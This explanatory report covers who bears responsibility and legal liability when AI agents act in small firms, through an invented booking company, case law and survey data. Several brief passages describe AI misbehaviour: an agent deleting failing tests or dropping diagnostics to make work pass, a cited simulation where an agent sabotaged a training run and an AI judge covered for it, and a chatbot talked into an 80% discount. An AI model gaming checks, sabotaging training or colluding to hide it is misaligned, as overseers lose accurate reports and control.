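# Assigning responsibility for AI agent actions inside small organizations

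## What an AI agent is and what happens when one engineer holds every role

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments, towards a goal someone has set. Companies use agents to change databases, release software updates, answer customers and draft documents. The deployer is the person or organization that uses an agent under its own authority. A vendor is a company that supplies the model, the agent software or the infrastructure the agent acts on.

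When an AI agent does something wrong, somebody has to find the mistake, explain it and cover any losses. A large organization divides that work among several people. In a small one, the same engineer may request the agent, build it, switch it on, monitor it and work out why it failed. Assigning responsibility there means deciding which of these jobs should belong to the engineer, which should belong to the rest of the organization or a vendor, and what to do about the lack of checks by a second person.

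### From an instruction to a changed record

In an invented example, a company of five people sells booking software to music schools. It has a founder, two people who look after sales and customers, a bookkeeper and one engineer. The engineer has set up an agent that deploys code (puts new versions of the software into live use), answers customers' emails and issues refunds. Having the agent issue refunds was her own idea, because she was tired of doing them by hand. The founder knows that the agent exists but has never looked at its settings.

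Suppose a school writes in to say that the company charged it twice for March. The agent works roughly like this:

1. The agent software assembles a text for the model. The text holds the engineer's standing instructions, the school's email and a list of available tools with a short description of each.
2. The model produces a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its values. Here the call is a search for the school's payments.
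3. The agent software, which is ordinary code, runs the search. To get into the payment system it uses a credential (a password, key or token) that the engineer supplied.
4. The result, two payments of $90, goes back into the text. The model produces another call, this time to refund one of them.
5. The payment company's system confirms that the key is valid and permits refunds. The money moves and the ledger changes.
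6. The model produces a reply to the school, the software sends it, and the loop ends.

Nobody at the company did anything after the email arrived. The check in step 5 tests only the key, not whether anyone at the company wanted this refund. Its result depends on the credential scope, meaning the set of actions that a key permits. If the engineer's key allows refunds of any size to any customer, a $100 limit in the standing instructions is only a request to the model.

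A chatbot built on the same model would only give advice about refunding one of the payments. A person would then have to open the payment company's website, find the school and press the button. That person might notice that the second $90 was for April. They might also be in a hurry and miss it, but they would have had a chance to notice. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, writes that "a chat interface looks like conversation while operational delegation looks like control", and that casual users often miss the difference.

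*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats model output, agent decision and agent action as separate things to govern. An error can enter at any of them. The model's reply to the school may misstate the refund policy, the agent may select a refund where the policy calls for a credit note, or the selection may be right but the money may go to another school with a similar name. Telling these errors apart afterwards requires a record that runs from the source data through the decision to the action and its effect.

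An agent can also do exactly what someone asked and still do damage. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes an agent asked to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could loosen a numerical tolerance or drop the diagnostic that reports the problem. Either change might let the simulation finish, but would hide the evidence the scientists need. Similarly, an agent at the booking company that has to get a new version live could delete the automated test that keeps failing.

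### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use these words interchangeably, and for most purposes that does no harm. Here it does, because the three can fall on different people.

A café makes one employee responsible for checking the fridge temperature every morning. Responsibility is a duty, assigned in advance, to see that something goes properly. One Saturday the employee skips the check, the fridge fails and six customers fall ill. On Monday the employee has to explain this to the owner and a health inspector, and may lose the job over it. Accountability means having to explain what happened and face the consequences. The customers want compensation, and they will usually seek it from the café, not the employee. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It becomes personal liability when it falls on an individual's own money, licence or liberty,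 whether or not the organization is also liable.

Now suppose the owner never gave anyone the job of checking the fridge. The customers are just as ill and the inspector still wants an explanation, so the owner turns to whoever was nearest. Similarly, in small companies that adopt agents informally, someone is often held accountable after something goes wrong even though nobody had been made responsible for preventing it.

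The agent can carry none of the three. DeBardeleben argues that human operators feel pressure before any particular decision because their jobs and reputations are at stake, and an agent has neither to lose. The deployer may be liable for what the agent does, but liability affects the agent only through the choices the deployer made when setting it up. At the booking company, the engineer's worry about her job affects how she sets the scope of the payment key in the afternoon, but has no further effect when the agent sends a refund at three in the morning. This argument is conceptual, not an experimental finding, and DeBardeleben concedes that the pressure on people is often weak too. Still, it gives a reason to care about who checks the settings before the agent runs, as well as who is liable afterward.

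### Seven roles and the checks between them

Separation of duties means arranging work so that no one person can request, approve, carry out and check the same action. Accountants use it to guard against fraud, for example by having one clerk enter an invoice and someone else sign the cheque. It also guards against honest mistakes, which are probably most of what goes wrong with agents in small firms.

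A larger organization might divide the work on an AI agent among seven roles. A requester wants a task done and says what it is for. A builder writes the agent's instructions and connects its tools. An approver decides whether the agent may go live, or whether a particular action may go ahead. A credential holder issues keys and sets what each permits. An operator runs the agent day to day and can stop it. A reviewer checks what it did. An incident investigator finds out what happened when something went wrong. Each time one person takes on two of these roles, the organization loses a particular check.

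| Roles that merge | Check that disappears |
|---|---|
| Requester and builder | The requester has to explain the need to somebody who can ask why. |
| Requester and approver | Somebody who does not need the result can refuse. |
| Builder and approver | A fresh reader goes through the instructions and tools before the agent runs. |
| Approver and credential holder | A "yes" gives no access by itself, because another person still has to issue the key. |
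| Credential holder and operator | Somebody with nothing to gain from a broad key decides how much it permits. |
| Operator and reviewer | A person who did not run the job reads the results without expecting them to be fine. |
| Reviewer and investigator | Somebody asks why the review missed the problem. |
| Builder and investigator | The inquiry can find the design at fault at no cost to the person who conducts it. |

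The engineer at the booking company holds all seven roles. Suppose she wrongly believes that the payment company caps each refund at $100. She builds and approves the agent on that belief, and sees no reason to narrow the key's permissions. When she skims the logs, she doesn't look for large refunds because she thinks they can't happen. After a $9,000 refund goes out, she may spend the first hours of her investigation looking for a fault at the payment company.

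As a hypothetical example, if a careful reader misses one serious mistake in five, three readers who err independently will all miss the same mistake about once in 125 times (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). One person who reads her own work three times will miss mistakes far more often than that, because she brings the misunderstanding that caused the mistake to every reading. Real reviewers are never fully independent. They share training, habits and deadlines, and in a large company the second signature can be a formality.

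DeBardeleben applies the same principle to the software, arguing that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. Adding a second AI agent as reviewer may not be enough. DeBardeleben cites simulated deployments by the AI company Anthropic in which one agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

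Merging the roles has advantages. One person who knows the whole system loses no information in handovers and can often repair a fault in minutes. The company also cannot hire a second engineer, so it cannot fully separate duties, but it can adopt substitutes, which auditors call compensating controls. The founder could start approving every deployment immediately, but the approval would be a formality if the founder cannot read code.

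### The moral crumple zone

A person who holds every role is also the obvious person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined that term for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the person's expense.

Elish's first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps, which made things much worse. Newspapers reported human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with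 the clogged pipe that set off the accident but chose to keep the reactor running.

The other main case is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 with 228 people on board. It is closer to the way people now supervise AI agents. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled an aircraft they could have saved. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Anything that goes wrong after the handover is, by definition, the pilot's failure. Elish writes of aviation: "While control has been effectively distributed, responsibility has not scaled accordingly." An agent that asks a human to click "approve" before each action can produce the same imbalance.

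The evidence is a close reading of a few accidents and their press coverage, so it shows how such blame can arise but not how often. Elish also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. By the time the public heard of it, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish studies public perception of blame rather than legal liability, though perception may influence liability.

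The idea only partly fits the engineer at the booking company. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who did not design their control room, she chose the key, wrote the instructions and decided that nobody needed to approve refunds, so some of the blame is fairly hers. But she did not train the model and does not control what its vendor changes in an update, and the founder decided that one engineer was enough. Because she holds all seven roles, her name is on every step, which makes the vendor's and founder's contributions hard to see. She also has no outside inquiry like the one that cleared the Therac-25 technicians, unless somebody pays for one.

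### How many small organizations are in this position

Estimates of AI use among small American firms range from about 20% to 66%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) is at the low end. The Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of firms every two weeks, asking whether they used AI in the past two weeks "in any business function", a wording it adopted in November 2025. In the period ending May 3, 2026, 19.8% of all firms said yes. The share was under 20% among firms with four or fewer employees and 37% among those with at least 250. Use had grown since December among firms with 20 or more employees, but had not changed significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts the same survey to August 9, 2026, and shows similar shares, with roughly a fifth of the smallest employers and more than a third of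 the largest using AI.

The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 46% of firms with 1 to 499 employees. The question was whether the business "or any of its employees" were using AI for work, and the definition included AI features of software the firm already had. The 5,248 firms that answered between September and November 2025 were a convenience sample, weighted to resemble the small-firm population. The highest figure, 66% in October 2026, comes from *Empowering Small Business* (2026) by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. That was up 8 points from a year earlier.

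Part of the gap comes from employees who use AI on their own initiative. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms, sometimes without the firm having formally adopted it. Where workers use AI without formal adoption, the firm is unlikely to have assigned responsibility for the results.

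These figures cover all AI use, much of which is help with writing. The uses closest to an agent's work are less common. Among the AI users in the Federal Reserve Banks' sample, 29% used it for customer service, 21% for process automation and 19% for coding. Multiplying the 21% by the 46% suggests that around one small employer in ten was automating processes with AI in late 2025, though an unknown part of that automation did not involve agents. The share of small employers automating processes with AI is probably higher a year later.

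One-person businesses matter most here because they have nobody to share the roles with. Roughly four in five small businesses in the United States have no paid employees except the owners, according to the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Chartbook on Nonemployer Firms* (2026). JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) uses payments from the bank accounts of 4.6 million small firms, so its results don't depend on how survey questions are worded. By December 2025, 15.3% of firms without employees and 26.1% of firms with employees had paid for an AI service at least once. These figures exclude free tools and AI features inside other software, so actual use is higher. The median small business that paid for AI spent about $30 a month in 2025, the price of one basic subscription.

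A lawyer who practises alone is in the same position as the solo engineer. The lawyer decides what research the case needs, instructs the agent, reviews the draft, holds the login to the court's filing system, files the document and, if the judge queries a citation, investigates their own work. But the lawyer can check the agent's work more easily, because one person can read an entire court filing before signing it, while the engineer's agent may take hundreds of actions in a night.

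## Finding who is legally liable: the company, the engineer or the vendor

Suppose the booking company's agent releases a new version of the software one night and deletes a term's worth of lessons at one of the music schools. Teachers turn up to empty rooms, parents ask for refunds, and the school wants its losses covered. The school cannot claim against the agent, because software is not a legal person and so cannot own money, owe a duty or appear in court. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, expects US courts to look past AI agents to the people and companies behind them.

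That leaves the company that deployed the agent, the engineer who set it up, and the vendors of the model and the software around it. The school may have a claim against more than one of them for the same loss.

The most detailed account of how ordinary law would handle such a claim is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026), which sets out how existing rules apply when AI causes harm that nobody intended. It was written for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, and it concludes that English law is mostly adequate without a special liability regime. The statement does not bind any court, though Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive. The statement is a forecast by senior practitioners in a field with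 very few decided cases, and the Taskforce's purpose gives it some reason to find English law adequate. It also leaves out some subjects, including, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the formation of contracts by AI, which matters when a chatbot makes a customer an offer.

### Why software is not like an employee

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a wrong its employee commits in the course of work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The employee is also liable. An AI agent cannot be liable for anything, so the employer has no liability to share. The Taskforce therefore concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, although an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses one carelessly.

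If a human support worker had carelessly deleted the school's bookings, a negligence claim could rest on that worker's carelessness alone. When the agent deletes them, the school has to identify a person who was careless, such as somebody who chose an unsuitable tool, gave it too much access or failed to watch it. At the booking company, that person is almost certainly the engineer. If she is an employee, the company is vicariously liable for her mistake in the ordinary way. In a small company, one employee's settings and decisions therefore become the main evidence in the case.

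An exception applies to non-delegable duties, which an organization keeps even when it hands the work to someone else. The Taskforce's example is a National Health Service trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that if a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, though it could ask the developer to contribute. Mishcon de Reya adds that the trust would be liable even if it had not been careless in allowing the tool's use. These duties are rare. Hospitals, schools and care homes can owe them, and every employer owes its staff a safe system of work, but a company that sells booking software is unlikely to owe one to its customers.

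### Contract, negligence and the defence that the AI did it

The school's easiest claim is probably in contract. If the booking company promised to keep the school's data safe, deleting the data breaks that promise whether a person or an agent did it, and the school doesn't have to show how the agent came to its decision. If the company promised only to take reasonable care, the school has to show that the company was careless. The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between businesses in an AI supply chain.

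People with no contract usually have to rely on negligence. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. On causation, English courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. This is easy to answer if the claim is that the engineer should have given the agent a key that could not delete records, because the bookings would then have survived. It is harder if the claim is that a better-worded instruction would have changed what the model did, because nobody may be able to reconstruct what it would have done. The Taskforce regards this kind of opacity as a familiar problem of proof.

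Foreseeability is more contentious. Negligence and product liability both depend on what somebody could have predicted, and Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, describes the worry that developers often cannot explain how a system reached a harmful decision. If nobody can predict an agent's behaviour, perhaps nobody is liable for it. The Taskforce, quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), considers a developer or deployer highly likely to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The words "of the kind" matter because, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI*, liability depends on whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. They say a deployer ought to expect harm of that type now that there are published cases of agents exceeding their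 instructions and doing irreversible things. They also propose a registration system for agents, so they have an interest in stressing the danger, but on this point they rely on long-established case law. An engineer who gives an agent a key that can delete a database will struggle to argue that a deletion was unforeseeable.

When harm really is unforeseeable and nobody was at fault, the victim usually has no claim outside contract, so the risk of harm "lies where it falls", as the Taskforce puts it.

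Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI, which can include the vendor, the company and the engineer. These defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still use other defences, including evidence on causation and foreseeability and evidence that somebody else was partly to blame. For example, the booking company could not argue that the agent decided on its own to delete the records, but it could argue that a fault at its database vendor would have destroyed them that night anyway.

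The section does not make anyone liable, so the school still has to prove its claim. Most courts would probably have rejected a defence that blames software even without a statute. The section may also be easy to get around, because it bars the argument that "the agent did this by itself" but still allows the argument that "nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do this", which rests on much the same facts. Courts will have to decide how far a defendant can use the second argument to reintroduce the first.

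### Three mistaken offers

An AI agent can cost a company money just by promising a customer something the company never agreed to. Three businesses have handled this differently.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Airline staff later said they could not, and Air Canada refused to honour what the chatbot had said. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and called it a remarkable submission. Sookman (2024) recounts in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that the tribunal found Moffatt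 had reasonably relied on the chatbot and would not otherwise have flown at the last minute at full fare. It awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes loss to someone who relies on it.

The second business was a small British shop whose owner described the problem anonymously on Reddit in February 2026. According to Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a customer spent about an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The shop's ordering system did not accept the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the comments box. The owner cancelled the order, returned the deposit and explained that the code was invalid, and no court has ruled on the matter.

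Medvi is an American telehealth company that one man built with help from his brother. When its customer service software quoted wrong prices, the founder honoured them and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) takes this account from a *New York Times* profile. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* accuses the newspaper of playing down the company's fake before-and-after photographs, so the pricing story also deserves some caution.

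The shop probably had a stronger legal position than Air Canada. Moffatt asked an ordinary question and believed the answer, while the shop's customer had worked on the chatbot for an hour and had seen the system reject the code. English courts have long refused to enforce a price the buyer knew was a mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller had quoted for hare skins by the pound when the trade priced them by the piece, and the buyer could not hold the seller to the quote.

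The legal basis of the claim also affects how much a company has to pay. Suppose a chatbot offers 80% off a £10,000 order. If the offer binds the company, it must supply the goods for £2,000 or pay the buyer roughly what the bargain was worth. If the claim is for misrepresentation, the company owes whatever the buyer lost by believing the offer, which may be nothing if the company returns the buyer's deposit the next day.

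Slaughter and May, summarizing the Taskforce, explain that a business can be liable for false statements when it presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf. Someone who only passes on text and labels it as AI output, without taking a view on whether it is true, probably isn't liable. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin therefore advise businesses to tell users that they are talking to an AI that may be wrong. Hinojosa objects that a routine disclaimer should not undo the trust a company invites by branding an official help channel. A warning right next to a quoted price seems more likely to help than one in the small print, but it also makes the chatbot less useful.

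The law may matter less than publicity when the sum is small. The OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) describes a dealership that withdrew its chatbot's inflated offer for a customer's car, then honoured it once the media took an interest.

### Whether the law of human agents fits AI agents

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control, and who can make contracts that bind the principal. Some scholars want courts to apply agency law to software. Desai and Riedl quote Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, urging society "to take seriously the word agent in its legal and social sense".

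Desai, who teaches business law, and Riedl, a computer scientist, think that would be a mistake. Legal agency requires consent from both sides, and software cannot consent. The law controls human agents through the threat of lawsuits, lost pay and dismissal, none of which deters a program. They also fear that if courts get used to treating software as a kind of person, it could acquire rights and separate liability, and companies could use that to avoid liability themselves, much as the tribunal understood Air Canada to be trying to do. They would rather use agency law as a list of problems to prevent, such as disloyalty and exceeding one's authority, mostly by technical means. For example, a seller's system can block a purchase by refusing the agent's order.

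Hinojosa takes the opposing view, relying on apparent authority. This doctrine binds a principal whose own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may make the deal. A shop arguably does this when it puts a chatbot behind its own logo where customers go for help. The shop chose the chatbot and can test it, while customers cannot tell which of its promises the shop has authorized. Hinojosa says applying the doctrine this way requires no new law and no legal personality for software. Frankfurt Kurnit also expect claimants to use apparent authority. They add ratification, which treats a company as having approved an unauthorized deal if it knowingly accepts the benefit.

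The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are mostly discussing different relationships. *Actual* authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning and picks the $150 courier over the $75 post. Whether that was authorized depends on whether a reasonable assistant would have thought so. It is hard to see how a court could ask that about a language model. *Apparent* authority depends on what the customer reasonably believed and what the company did to cause that belief. The customer and the company are both still there when software replaces the assistant. Agency law therefore seems fairly useful for deciding what a company owes its customers, but not for settling matters between the company and its agent. A court that finds the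 language of agency law awkward can often reach a similar result through misrepresentation, as the tribunal did in *Moffatt*, except where the customer wants the bargain itself enforced.

### When the vendor is liable

After an incident, the booking company's founder may want the developer that trained the model to pay. The Taskforce's statement provides limited support for this. According to the statement, the developer of a narrow application is likely to be liable more often than the developer of a general-purpose model, who could not have foreseen or tested every use. A firm that sells a ready-made refund agent to small businesses is therefore more likely to be liable than the laboratory whose model the agent runs on. By the same reasoning, if the booking company sells its own scheduling agent to music schools, it becomes the developer of a narrow application.

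American claimants are testing whether vendors can be held liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue a discrimination claim against the vendor of a screening tool, on the theory that the vendor acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent in this case is a company, unlike in the chatbot cases, so it fits the legal definition easily. The court has not decided that Workday discriminated. Blycha and colleagues also describe a suit that the State of California filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. Neither case gives a small customer a quick way to recover its money. A customer's claim against its own vendor depends mainly on their contract, which usually caps the amount.

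Product liability would be a stronger claim, because the victim does not have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and caused the harm. In Britain it currently covers AI inside physical goods, such as robots, but probably not software sold by itself. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the rules.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the old rules. Member states have until the same date to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. If a state is late, a claimant generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company and has to use the existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

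Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property, or the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. It does not cover financial loss without such damage. The music school therefore could not use it to recover lost lesson fees. If the booking software destroyed a pupil's practice recordings, the pupil could perhaps claim against the booking company as the software's manufacturer, since the directive has no exemption for small firms. The EU drafted a separate directive on liability for AI but dropped it, so each member country's law still governs negligence claims.

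### Who acts when an agent uses somebody else's website

Agents increasingly shop, book and look things up on websites whose owners may not want them there. A US appeals court ruled on one such case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, on 4 August 2026. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome on the site. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 it won an order keeping the assistant off the site while the case continued.

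The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order because of how the assistant is designed. According to Ropes & Gray, the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the court read that word as meaning a person. It held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected a further request from Amazon in September, and the ruling stands.

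This ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They decided what "access" means under computer-access law, on the facts of this case and at an early stage. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does. Ropes & Gray point out that the outcome might differ for an agent that contacts another company's servers directly.

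The case still matters to a small company, because it is more likely to be the user than the vendor. Eric Goldman, an internet law professor who comments on the case alongside McCarthy, asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users instead. The judges read the statute narrowly, partly because they worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. But they also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. If the booking company's agent orders supplies from a site whose terms forbid AI agents, the site's owner may have a contract claim against the company that holds the account.

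### What the engineer risks personally

A company is a legal person separate from its owners, so when it cannot pay its debts, creditors can usually take what the company owns but not the shareholders' homes. This does not protect people from liability for their own torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence or defamation. A delivery driver who negligently runs someone over at work is personally liable to the victim, and so is the employer. Most victims claim against the employer because it has money or insurance, which may be why many employees do not know they could be liable.

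Software engineers get more protection from a different rule, which restricts negligence claims for purely economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, an English case from 1972, workmen carelessly cut a power cable and stopped a steel factory for the night. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on four more batches it could have made had the power stayed on.

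The wiped bookings look more like the four lost batches, because the school has lost money. Its negligence claim against the engineer would probably fail, although courts have not settled whether deleted data can count as damaged property. The school would instead claim against the company under the contract. Negligence claims for economic loss tend to fail on the first thing the claimant must prove, the duty of care. Bristows' *Can AI be sued*, discussing the Taskforce's draft, says that the negligence analysis is essentially the same for physical and economic loss, but this is true only of the list of things to prove.

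The rule does not block a claim against someone who took personal responsibility for advice or a service on which the claimant reasonably relied. *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods*, which the House of Lords decided in 1998, shows how hard that can be to prove against someone who works through a company. A couple bought a health-food franchise on the strength of careless profit forecasts, and the shop failed. The franchise company went out of business, so the couple sued the man who ran it and owned most of it. They lost because he had never given them any personal assurance. An engineer who leaves assurances to the company is in a similar position, but emailing a worried customer to say "I've checked this myself and I'll make sure your data is safe" weakens that position.

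The rule also doesn't protect the engineer from liability for other torts. She can be personally liable if the agent drives a machine that injures someone, or if she knowingly deceives a customer. She may also be liable for defamation. Under the Taskforce's approach, a person publishes a statement by taking part in or authorizing its publication, and Mishcon de Reya lists manual review of the AI's output as one thing that makes it more likely that a person has done so. If the agent drafts an email accusing a named teacher of stealing fees and the engineer clicks "approve", she may have published it. Reviewing messages makes such an email much less likely to go out, but it can make her liable for one she misses, which is a legal version of Elish's moral crumple zone.

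How much of this the engineer has to pay herself depends on her legal status.

**Employee.** The company is the party to the customer contracts, and it is also vicariously liable for torts the employee commits at work. In some places it must reimburse her as well. Section 2802 of the California Labor Code requires an employer to cover an employee's necessary losses from doing the job or following instructions. This includes unlawful instructions, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. An employee cannot sign this right away. American agency law more generally requires a principal to indemnify an agent who acted within their authority, which Desai and Riedl illustrate with the assistant's courier bill. English law is less generous. In 1957 the House of Lords allowed an employer's insurer to recover its payout from a lorry driver who had carelessly reversed into his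 own father. Insurers later agreed not to use this right except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. Even where an employee has a right to indemnity, she can recover only what the employer is able to pay.

A company can sue a freelance engineer under her contract if she does careless work. The company is not usually vicariously liable for an independent contractor, and section 2802 does not protect one. But the company cannot avoid liability to its customers by blaming the freelancer, because it made the promises to them and may have been careless in choosing or supervising her. Courts decide whether she is a contractor by looking at how she actually works, whatever the company calls her.

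If the engineer is a director, company law protects her from the company's debts but not from liability for torts she commits or directs. She also owes the company a duty of reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues argue that directors must keep themselves informed, so harm from agents nobody approved falls within what they ought to have known. That reasoning applies most directly to the booking company's founder, who has never looked at the agent's settings. Because directors owe this duty to the company and not to its customers, it tends to matter in a small firm only when the firm fails and a liquidator looks for money.

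An engineer who works as a sole trader has no separate company, so she is personally bound by every promise to a customer, and a customer who wins in court can go after her savings. Forming a company would protect her from future contract debts, but she would still be liable for her own torts.

Professional rules can add duties for lawyers, accountants and others in regulated work, whichever of these they are.

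Some organizations have to name a responsible person in advance. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and school admissions. Refunding double payments is not one of them, but deciding which children get a place at a music school probably is. As passed in 2024, the Act applied this duty from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, to December 2027 at the latest for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, so the Act's current text may give a later date.

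A small company has difficulty finding one person with both the authority and the technical skill to oversee an agent. The founder has the authority but cannot read the logs. The engineer can read them, but she would need the founder's agreement that she may switch the agent off even when that loses a sale. The legal duty falls on the company as deployer, and naming the engineer as overseer does not transfer it to her.

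The table below applies these rules to the five-person company, assuming the engineer is an employee and the company operates under English or Californian law. Courts have decided very few cases like these, so the entries are only likely outcomes.

| What the agent does | The company | The engineer | The vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a school's bookings, using a key that allowed it | Probably liable in contract | Probably not liable to the school, whose loss is economic | Liable only if its product failed to do what its contract promised |
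| Tells a school that it may cancel without charge, and the school relies on this | Probably liable, because the message went out in its name | Not liable unless she gave a personal assurance | Unlikely to be liable, especially for a general-purpose model |
| Gives an 80% discount to a customer who spent an hour pressing for it | Can probably refuse, and should return any deposit | Not liable | Unlikely to be liable |
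| Refunds $9,000 to the wrong school | Bears the loss, but can ask for the money back as a mistaken payment | Not liable to any customer; the company could discipline her | Depends on its contract with the company |
| Emails parents a false claim that a teacher stole fees | Probably liable for defamation | Possibly liable if she approved the email | Unlikely to be liable, though the law is unsettled |
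| Orders supplies from a site whose terms forbid AI agents | May face a contract claim from the site's owner | Probably not liable, if the account is the company's | Not the one who "accessed" the site under US hacking law if its product works as Comet did; other claims remain open |

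## Checking which professional duties fall on one person

A careless solicitor can be sued for damages, like anyone else, but can also lose the right to practise, even if the client has lost no money and does not want to sue. Professions tie work to a named person in four ways. A licence determines who may do the work. A signature or seal shows which licence holder vouches for a document. Courts compare the work with a standard of care, usually what a competent member of the same profession would have done. A disciplinary body can investigate licence holders and suspend or remove them.

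Professional duties are the same in a small office as in a large one. In a large firm, one lawyer may research a brief, a second write it and a partner sign it, while a sole practitioner owes the same duties alone. Regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI, so rules written before AI agents existed still matter a good deal.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers papers filed in civil cases in US federal trial courts. At least one lawyer on the case must sign each paper. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, sets out what a lawyer certifies by presenting one, to the best of their knowledge and after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances":

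- The paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
- Its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing it.
- Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or the paper identifies them as likely to have it after further investigation.
- Its denials of fact rest on the evidence, or on a reasonable lack of information that the paper admits to.

In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a signer cannot pass this duty to a colleague, because by signing, the signer tells the court that he "personally has applied his own judgment". A lawyer who cannot pass the duty to a partner can hardly pass it to an AI agent. The Court also held that the rule allowed sanctions only against the individual signer, not the firm. Since a 1993 amendment, a firm normally shares the sanction, but a sole practitioner still bears it alone.

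Under Rule 11, judges ask what the lawyer knew or should have known when filing, and any sanction should go no further than deterrence requires. An opponent who seeks sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing. Judges who raise the matter on their own initiative don't have to, and Richmond notes that some appeals courts therefore require a finding of bad faith in such cases. There, a lawyer who carelessly trusted an agent might escape Rule 11 sanctions, although judges have other powers and a disciplinary body could still act.

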